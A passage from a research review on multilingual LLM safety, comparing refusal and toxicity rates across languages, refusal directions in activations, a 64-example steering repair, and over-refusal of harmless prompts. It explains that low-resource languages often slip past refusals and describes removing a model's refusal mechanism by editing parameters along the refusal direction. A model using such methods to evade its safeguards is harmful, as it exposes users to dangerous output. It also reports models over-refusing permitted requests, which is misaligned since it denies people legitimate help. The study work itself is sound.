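Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably begins in pretraining, because the data contains too little text in these languages. To test this, they applied the same multilingual SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual data. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the tuned Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource groups, so the extra pretraining made the model slightly safer but did not narrow the gap between the groups.

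The researchers also tested GPT-4, without a base version for comparison. Its harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. The gap was large even though GPT-4 was a strong model for its time and had undergone far more safety work than their own versions.

### Why the two kinds of harm give different results

The choice of languages explains only part of the contrast. Li, Yong and Bach tested 17 languages with a moderate or large amount of text, while Shen and colleagues included Kamba and Igbo, which have little. But both studies tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on English alone and tested it in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, among other languages. Li, Yong and Bach found that toxic output fell by more than half on average across their 17 languages, while Shen and colleagues found that the harmful rate in those four fell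 by only about 4 points.

Making a continuation less toxic is a different task from refusing a request. To reduce toxicity, a model only has to make certain kinds of words less likely, and it may use many of the same internal components for words with similar meanings in different languages. To refuse, it has to identify what is being requested, identify that answering would do harm, and write something else. A model that handles a language poorly can fail at any of these steps. The scoring also differs. An incoherent continuation counts as a success in a toxicity test because it contains no insults, while an incoherent reply is left out of Shen and colleagues' harmful rate.

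The training data differs as well. Li, Yong and Bach trained on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then measured toxicity, the same property the pairs contrasted. DPO made the toxic text less likely, whereas Shen and colleagues' SFT only trained the model to imitate good answers. Shen and colleagues' dataset also consisted of noisy judgements about whole conversations.

An experiment in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* started with Llama 3.1 models whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled. The researchers trained them with DPO on about 2,900 harmful requests in English, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful response as the rejected one. They then measured how often harmful requests in 12 European languages led to harmful responses. Their "low-resource" group was Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which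 all have much more text available than Kamba.

| Version | 8 billion parameters, high-resource | 8 billion, low-resource | 70 billion, high-resource | 70 billion, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals disabled | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| After English-only DPO | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |

With refusals disabled, the models' output was almost equally harmful in the two groups of languages. The original models, with refusals intact, were safer in both groups, but their safety differed between the groups, the same pattern Shen and colleagues found in Llama 2. Tuning on English data then removed most of the harmful output in all 12 languages. The larger model did worse than the smaller one in the low-resource group, and it still gave harmful responses to about 20% of requests in Slovenian.

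Training on English can therefore spread refusals widely, at least among European languages and when the data teaches refusal directly. But these models had already been safety-tuned once, so DPO may have restored a behavior they had largely kept, which would be easier than teaching it to a base model. The researchers conclude that training only on English is not enough to ensure safety in other languages.

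### Refusal rates in more recent models

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals in 23 languages, using three tuned models from 2024. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, those with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and the rest as low-resource. The last group was Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each model received 572 harmful requests per language and refused this share of them:

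| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The drop from medium-resource to low-resource languages is much larger than the drop from high-resource to medium-resource languages. A study that stops at languages like Korean and Hindi, as the toxicity studies had to, would miss most of the problem.

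Refusal rates also varied widely between models. In Swahili, Gemma 2 refused 86% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 refused 23%. The amount of web text in a language doesn't fully predict the refusal rate. Llama 3.1 refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, fewer than in Hindi or Persian, which have less web text. The models also refused harmless requests more often in low-resource languages, at about 10% on average, so a general tendency to refuse less in those languages can't explain the gap. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models often detect the harm internally but fail to act on it.

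A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still give a useless answer. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful answers, so their 43.9% refusal rate doesn't mean that the other 56.1% of responses were dangerous. The two measures can differ widely. Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 19% of harmful requests in Polish in their study, while *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports harmful responses to about 2% of a different set of Polish requests.

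These are small open models, and Aziz and colleagues did not test their base versions. The companies behind today's leading assistants generally don't release base versions, so outsiders can measure the gap between languages in a finished product but can't tell how much of it tuning caused.

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. It reports that the model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The direction matches the other studies, but the evidence is weak. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single response changes a rate by about 7 percentage points. The English requests were also worded much more bluntly than the others, so wording could explain part of the gap. The scoring software recognized refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot",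 so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also counted very short responses as refusals, whatever they contained.

### Instructions in a prompt are not tuning

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that alignment can even make a model more harmful in some languages, and calls this "alignment backfire". In each simulation, ten copies of a model played residents of a closed facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Fukui varied how many of the copies received an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

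The outcome score rose with private-thought markers and sexual words in the conversation and fell with protective words. Giving more characters the instruction lowered this score by 1.8 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, eight showed the expected improvement, and the other eight showed no effect or a worse score.

Fukui changed the prompts, not the models' parameters. Every copy, with or without the instruction, came from an already tuned model, so the experiment provides no evidence that instruction tuning or alignment tuning reverses safety in Japanese or any other language. The result about prompts also needs caution, because keyword counts are a rough measure of harm and the reversal in Japanese did not appear in all three model families tested. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the instruction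 was always in English or translated into each language.

### How translation and automatic judges affect the results

Most of this research depends on translated requests. A poor translation can make a request nonsensical, and if the model responds with nonsense, the researchers will record that as a weakness in the model. Shen and colleagues machine-translated both the requests and the responses, and both steps are likely to be least reliable in the languages where they found the most harm.

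Aziz and colleagues checked their translations by translating them back into English and automatically comparing the meanings. Scores for the harmful requests ranged from 88 out of 100 in Khmer to 96 in Italian and Dutch, so it is unlikely that the requests had generally lost their meaning. The scores don't show whether the translations sounded natural, or whether a Khmer speaker would find them as plainly harmful as an English speaker would.

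Translation can also change toxicity. Jain and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.73 between the toxicity scores of original texts and their translations, but many individual texts could still become milder or harsher.

LLM judges also make errors. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify refusals and had people check 600 of its decisions on responses in the six low-resource languages. The people agreed with the judge 92.5% of the time, but the judge tended to overcount refusals, finding 146 where people found 127. The true refusal rates in low-resource languages may therefore be lower than the published ones. The human checkers also relied on machine translations of the responses, so they could have missed the same things as the judge.

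Different automatic classifiers also measure different things. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective with Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, on English text. Their scores usually agreed. But a diary entry full of swearing about a bad day scored 0.93 on Perspective and less than 0.01 on Llama Guard, while an advertisement for marijuana seeds scored 0.08 on Perspective and 0.93 on Llama Guard. A low toxicity score in a language is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests in it.

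The available tests are also limited in the languages they cover. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that many relied entirely on automatic translation of existing tests. About 90% of the datasets included at least one of the world's best-resourced languages, while fewer than 8% included any language with almost no digital text. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets and Burmese in one. Published averages for languages "other than English" may therefore mainly describe Chinese, French and Italian.

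A translated test also covers only the harms that its English-speaking writers thought of. Aziz and colleagues tested their three models on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau that native speakers wrote or edited. The prompts cover local subjects such as regional separatism and religious tensions. Qwen2.5 refused 6.0% of them, Gemma 2 refused 14.9% and Llama 3.1 refused 16.2%. These rates are far below the models' averages on translated requests, even in low-resource languages. Some of the prompts concern misleading information or too much reliance on chatbots, where a careful answer could be safer than a refusal, so a model that didn't refuse did not necessarily give a harmful answer. But Gemma 2 looked by far the safest of the three on the translated requests, where it refused 70% in the low-resource group, and hardly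 different from Llama 3.1 on IndoSafety.

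## Why safety training carries over to some languages and not others

Toxicity scores and refusal rates measure what a model writes. Researchers have also examined the numbers a model computes before it writes, to find out why English training makes its Korean text less toxic but the model still fails to refuse many harmful requests in Amharic.

### Activations and directions

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers updates in turn. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, each list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Researchers often read the list at the last token of a prompt, because that list can reflect the whole prompt.

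Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar lists. To look for a representation of harmfulness, researchers run a model on many harmful and many harmless prompts, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones.

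In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, harmful English prompts average (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Any prompt then has a harm score:

score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 2.3, halfway between the two English averages. Two other languages might look like this:

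| Language | Harmful average | Score | Harmless average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Language A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0, −2) | −1.6 |
| Language B | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The model would refuse a typical harmful request in English but not in A or B. In A, harmful and harmless prompts still have very different scores, so lowering the threshold to 0 would solve the problem. In B, their scores are almost the same, so no threshold would help much. Real models have no explicit threshold, and researchers disagree about whether low-resource languages are more like A or B.

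A direction in a model's activations may correlate with a behavior without causing it, so researchers also shift the activations along that direction and check whether the behavior changes.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that respond to particular patterns in the activations. When a neuron responds, it adds its own fixed list of numbers to the activations, which makes some words more likely. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a direction in the activations associated with toxicity. They then searched for neurons whose additions pointed in that direction. Some promoted swear words, and one promoted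 words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

The researchers then ran DPO with the English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text that Li, Yong and Bach later used. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" changed from a swear word to "work". But the toxic neurons had hardly changed. Tiny changes throughout the model had altered the activations that reached them, so they responded less and the model wrote toxic text less often, although it was still able to.

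Lee later helped to correct part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set only the toxic neurons in four untuned models to their activity levels after DPO. Toxicity fell by 2.5% to 24% as much as it did with DPO. DPO had slightly shifted the activity of neurons throughout each model. Just over half of them now pushed the output less towards toxicity and the rest pushed it more, but the overall effect was to reduce toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied the changes in all the neurons that now pushed less towards toxicity, it fell further than with DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two.

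Li, Yong and Bach found 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the multilingual model mGPT, that promoted toxic concepts and were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of them promoted related words in several languages at once. One raised the probability of "corrupt", "propaganda" and "fraud", along with the German word for politician and part of the Russian word for propaganda. Turning down all 36 cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

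After DPO on English alone, the same neurons were less active in all 17 languages. This offers a simple explanation for the transfer. If Spanish and English insults depend on the same neurons, training that reduces those neurons' activity in English also reduces it in Spanish. The correction by Yang and colleagues suggests that the 36 neurons may account for only part of DPO's effect in mGPT. The explanation could still hold for the rest of the effect if DPO's other changes also affect components that languages share, but the researchers tested neurons only in mGPT.

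### Matching translated sentences

If transfer depends on shared components, it should work best for languages whose sentences produce activations similar to those of their English translations. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity with sentence retrieval. For each translation of 200 toxic English prompts, they looked for the English prompt with the most similar activations. Retrieval accuracy is how often that prompt was the correct translation, averaged over the model's layers.

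After English DPO, toxicity fell by a larger percentage in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73, so differences in accuracy account for about half of the variation in these reductions between languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest accuracy and the largest reductions, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions. The pattern was similar in Llama 2 and BLOOM.

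This test needs only translated sentences, so a developer could use it to predict where English training will work before doing any. It can't show why a language matches English well. The best-matched languages are both closely related to English and plentiful in the pretraining data, and 17 languages are too few to separate those two causes. Because of the toxicity classifier, the study also couldn't include languages with very little text, where a prediction would be most useful.

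### Two explanations for missing refusals

Refusals also seem to depend on a mechanism that languages share. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction in the models' activations for each language. The directions were roughly parallel, and shifting activations along the English one also changed how often models refused in the other languages. A model that fails to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba therefore probably has a mechanism for refusing that Yoruba requests do not reliably trigger.

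One explanation for why safety training doesn't carry over to some languages is that the model represents harm poorly in them, as in language B. Shen and colleagues similarly attributed the gap between languages to scarce pretraining text, but they inferred this from the models' outputs and did not examine activations.

Wang and colleagues measured how clearly a model's activations separated harmful and harmless prompts into two groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German, and the harmful requests that escaped refusal lay between the groups. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Separation on this scale is evidently a poor guide to safety in that model. The researchers also note that they measured activations at the layer where the model triggers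 a refusal. The model detects harm earlier, so a signal of harm could exist and fade before that layer.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test with a larger Qwen2.5 model and three more languages. This time, the languages with poor separation were the ones with high compliance:

| Language | Harmful requests the model complied with | Separation |
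|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

However, Ivanova measured every language at the layer that worked best for English. At that layer, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. The two were more alike at later layers, while the best match for Tajik was at an earlier layer. Measuring all languages at one layer can therefore make a signal look absent when it is stronger at another.

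Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They calculated how much of the English direction each language kept:

retained share = (d_English · d_other) / (d_English · d_English)

Here d is the difference between a language's harmful and harmless averages, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the invented example, language A keeps 72% and language B keeps 4%. In real models, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and often slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

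These figures look like language B, but Oppong and colleagues think the models often encode the relevant concepts without connecting them to refusal. One reason is that literal translations and culturally localized versions of the harmful prompts differed from harmless prompts in nearly the same way. This shows that a model treats the two versions alike, but it could do so without recognizing either as harmful. A more direct reason is that Mistral once answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so it presumably understood the request. However, this is a single example, and the measurements are correlations.

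Aziz and colleagues make the strongest case for the second explanation, that the model represents harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. They computed one harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages they studied. They then measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused.

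AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays high even if every score in a language drops. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower, as in language A. Strengthening the harm signal restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger boost than high-resource ones.

### A repair with 64 examples per language

If the signal is present but too weak, a few examples in a language should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that uses a prompt's activations along ten directions taken from high-resource languages. They trained it on examples in those languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Their method shifts the model's activations towards refusal when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and away from it when the label is harmless, without changing the model's parameters.

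The researchers scored the results by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. These are the averages for six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
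| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same examples, two earlier methods of steering activations, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8 respectively. CAST was therefore no better than leaving the models unsteered, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of harmless requests. The new method raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

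In Yoruba, Qwen2.5's activations distinguished harmful from harmless requests much better than its refusals did. Unmodified, the model refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. With the classifier, it refused 87.2% of the harmful requests and 48.6% of the harmless ones. The method did not retrain the model, and 64 examples are far too few to teach it what is harmful in a new language, so the activations must already have contained something that distinguished the two kinds of request. The threshold alone can't explain the gain, because a classifier that used the same examples with a random direction did worse on all three models.

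About a third of harmful requests still went unrefused. Aziz and colleagues divided them by whether the classifier had missed the harm or had flagged it without producing a refusal. All figures are shares of harmful requests:

| Model | Still not refused | Classifier missed the harm | Flagged but not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 37.3% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 9.2% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.1% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

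A better classifier could fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma 2 but only about a third of those in Qwen2.5. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5, yet the model refused only 32%. Ivanova found a similar result in the larger Qwen2.5, where strengthening the English refusal signal cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian but left it above 40% in Bashkir and Tajik. A missing or weak signal doesn't fully explain such cases. The model may be unable to write a recognizable refusal in the language, and the judge that Aziz and colleagues used counted garbled text as a failure to refuse.

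The method also worked on IndoSafety, the prompts that native speakers of Indonesian languages wrote or edited. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen2.5, from 15% to 89% in Gemma 2 and from 16% to 60% in Llama 3.1. The classifier missed only about 3% of the prompts about local sensitivities, so the cultural content did not stop the classifier from detecting harm. But Qwen2.5 failed to refuse 39% of these prompts after the classifier had flagged them, and Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 50%. Both rates were higher than the models' rates for IndoSafety as a whole.

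### Harmless requests that look harmful

The harmless prompts in these experiments were everyday instructions. A classifier could distinguish them from requests for malware by topic or wording, without detecting harm as such. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, therefore repeated the test with XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. They trained classifiers on English activations and applied them to nine other languages without any examples from those languages. The table gives the AUC for some of the languages in Qwen2.5:

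| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With everyday prompts, every language looks fine, much as Aziz and colleagues found. With look-alikes, the classifier is only slightly better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. (The paper's description of XSTest confuses the harmful and harmless halves, but swapping the labels would not change how well a classifier separates them.)

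Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole cause. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts survived translation into the language and back about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that models split words in some languages into many tokens. Qwen2.5 used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. But it used about as many in Hindi as in Amharic, and Hindi lost far less accuracy. With nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of splitting from that of scarce training text. They also measured the signal in every language at the layer that worked best for English, so they may have underestimated it in languages where it peaks at a different layer, such as Bashkir and Tajik.

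### Whether the explanations conflict

The measurements do seem to conflict in one case, Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues report a retained share, which is the gap between average harmful and harmless scores along the English direction, divided by the same gap in English. A small share is compatible with a high AUC if the scores within each group vary little, but a negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for literal translations into both languages, while Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance. It is very unlikely that both results would hold for the same prompts.

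The two studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues adapted a set of questions that a model should not answer, and native speakers corrected the translations. Aziz and colleagues used machine translations of requests from tests of attacks on models, many of them blunt commands, and compared them with everyday tasks. They also derived their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences could matter, and the XSTest results make the choice of prompts a strong candidate explanation.

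Cultural localization seems to matter less. In the study by Oppong and colleagues, localized prompts usually kept about as little of the English direction as literal translations did, so most of the loss came with the change of language.

The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. In a low-resource language, a model often has a rough signal that separates obviously harmful requests from everyday ones, but it is too weak to trigger refusals reliably. The finer signal needed to separate a harmful request from an innocent one in similar words is poor or missing. Both problems could come from scarce pretraining text. On a four-option knowledge test in four of the low-resource languages, the models that Aziz and colleagues used scored between 23% and 35%, where guessing gives 25%. Models this weak in a language might still detect a few words that indicate harm.

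The mix also varies by model, as the different failures that remained in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 suggest.

The repair by Aziz and colleagues can use only the existing signal of whether a request is harmful. If a classifier separates harmful Amharic requests from similarly worded innocent ones as poorly as Balani and Panda found, a threshold low enough to catch most of the harmful requests would also catch most of the innocent ones. An Amharic speaker who asked how to kill a computer process might then be refused. Aziz and colleagues measured over-refusal only on everyday prompts, and Balani and Panda did not test the repair, so neither study shows how often this would happen.

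## Costs that fall on speakers of other languages

Safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer them less fully. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with copies that had the refusal mechanism disabled, to test whether this loss of helpfulness is the same in every language.

### Comparing a model with a copy that rarely refuses

To make such a copy, a developer finds the direction in a model's activations that triggers refusals, then changes the parameters so that the model can no longer write along it. This involves no further training. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, decides which answer is more helpful. The Safety Cost in a language L is how often the copy wins:

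Cost(L) = P(the copy's answer is more helpful than the original's, in language L)

extra cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

In an invented example, the judge prefers the copy on 45 of 100 Thai prompts, prefers the original on 35, and calls 20 ties. Ties count as half, so the copy's win rate is 55%. If the copy wins 30 of 100 English prompts, loses 50 and ties 20, its win rate in English is 40%, and Thai has an extra disadvantage of 15 points. The real scoring also gave clear preferences more weight than slight ones, and averaged two judgements made with the answers in opposite orders.

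The researchers took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's harder set, and GPT-4o translated them. These are the average costs over the three sets:

| Language | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Qwen3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| French | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.0% | – |
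| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| Ukrainian | 56.1% | 41.2% | 44.7% | – |

The Qwen3 column is for answers without a reasoning step. The paper's full table also lists Qwen3 figures that are apparently for answers with reasoning. In those, Chinese had the highest cost (47.5%) and Ukrainian the lowest (30.0%).

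Yoon and colleagues write that speakers of other languages consistently pay more than English speakers. This is true for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but the results for Llama 3.3 were mixed, and English had the highest cost in Qwen3.

The name "Safety Cost" can also mislead. A score of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful, so at 38% the original model usually gave the better answer. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the original did better on average in every language, but its lead was smaller outside English. Gemma 3 did show a net loss on the harder OR-Bench prompts, where its copy won slightly more than half the comparisons in Vietnamese, Arabic and Ukrainian.

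### Protection gained in return

The researchers also gave both versions harmful requests in English and five other languages, and subtracted the original's rate of unsafe responses from the copy's. In English, Gemma 3's copy responded unsafely 83.8% of the time and the original 5.4%, a difference of 78.4 percentage points.

They describe a "double penalty" when a language has a higher cost than English and a smaller gain in safety. They say this is true of most languages, but in their tables it is true of 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 in Vietnamese, where the original responded unsafely to 16.2% of harmful requests, compared with 7.9% in English. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the safety gains in other languages were within three points of the English ones, so speakers of those languages got about the same protection at a higher cost.

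The researchers argue that Qwen3's costs are lower outside English because its safety behavior often fails to engage there, so the savings are not real. Korean fits this explanation, since the model responded unsafely to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean and 6.7% in English. But the rate in Thai was the same as in English, and the rate in Chinese was lower (3.5%), so the lower cost in those two languages may be a real advantage.

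### Refusals and thinner answers

Refusals explain much of the difference between languages on the harder OR-Bench prompts. Gemma 3 refused 22% of these harmless prompts in English, 53% in Vietnamese and 52% in Ukrainian, while its copy refused none. Qwen2.5 refused 12% in English and 39% in Ukrainian.

On XSTest, Qwen2.5 refused 9% of prompts in both English and Korean, but its cost was 34.5% in English and 52.0% in Korean. The rest of the cost must come from the answers it gave. In one English example, a user asked how to check that security cameras work. The original Qwen2.5 listed ten steps and the copy listed fourteen, including checks on camera movement and alarms. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. A user who saw only the ten-step list would have no reason to think anything was missing.

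In every language, when both versions answered, the judge's most common reasons for preferring one were practical detail and breadth. Such a judge may favor longer answers, so Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs of similar length. Gemma 3's average extra cost fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0, so length explains some but not most of the gap.

### Is the copy a fair comparison?

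Ideally, the comparison would use a model that follows instructions but has had no safety tuning. Developers rarely release one, and a base model can't reliably hold a conversation. Disabling a model's refusals is a substitute, but it may leave other effects of safety tuning in place. With refusals disabled, Llama 3.3 still responded unsafely to only about a third of harmful requests, compared with 60% to 85% for the other models. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the side effects of its safety tuning.

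Disabling refusals can also damage a model. On general tests, the copy of Qwen2.5 with refusals disabled scored 2.5 points below the original in English and at most 1.4 points below it in other languages. A copy that is worse in English wins less often there, which makes the English cost look lower. The researchers checked for this with 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger safety behavior. On these, Qwen2.5's average extra cost disappeared (−0.1 points), so general damage is unlikely to explain its extra cost on sensitive prompts. Gemma 3's extra cost fell to 6.2 points, about a third of its original value, so part of it isn't specific to sensitive prompts.

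In a further check that used no altered copies, the researchers trained two models from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Both models trained on the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over six languages, plus 20,000 further examples, which were ordinary instructions for one model and English safety data for the other. The penalty from the safety data was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it so badly.

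Yoon and colleagues point out that both methods show the highest cost for English in the Qwen3 family. This agreement supports the method, but Qwen3 is the exception to the main finding that costs are higher outside English. English safety data probably affected English most because its effects only partly transferred to other languages. The evidence for higher costs outside English in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 still comes only from the altered copies.

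The human check was small but encouraging. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged just under 100 pairs, and agreed with GPT-5-mini about 77% of the time in all three languages. Most disagreements were about whether to call a tie. When both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody checked the Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai judgements this way, although a second AI judge, GPT-5.2, found similar gaps in Chinese, Korean and Thai.

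### Over-refusal in other tests

Other studies also suggest that the pattern depends on the model. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the United States and China in eight languages, mostly with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. Each model refused much more often in some languages than in others, but those languages differed from model to model, so the effects largely cancelled out when averaged across models. Some of the requests were questionable, so not every refusal was a mistake.

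The amount of training text doesn't predict over-refusal well either. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hate speech without the hate. Models wrongly refused far more of these requests in Spanish, while refusals in Chinese were consistently rare. Sentence length didn't explain the difference, and the paper suggests slang and idioms as possible causes.

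*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. *HealMed* (2026) found the opposite pattern with medical questions, where GPT-4o refused none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% across nine languages, so this particular problem may be shrinking.

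A prompt's context can affect refusals as much as its language does. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), adding a supreme-court context to harmless prompts about violence raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. For the Swiss model Apertus, refusals rose sharply in French but much less in German.

Fewer refusals can be bad for speakers of a language when the prompts are harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama 3.1 refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 had the highest refusal rate in Somali, at only 60%.

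### Whose preferences the models learn

Someone has to judge whether a refusal is mistaken or an answer is helpful. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors made these judgements, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, nearly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, 17% were American, and seven other countries had one respondent each. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree.

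The group was therefore international, but it didn't represent any country's population. OpenAI had also chosen the contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The researchers acknowledged that the model was also learning their own preferences. They thought one model couldn't satisfy everyone at once, and suggested building models that could adapt to the preferences of different groups.

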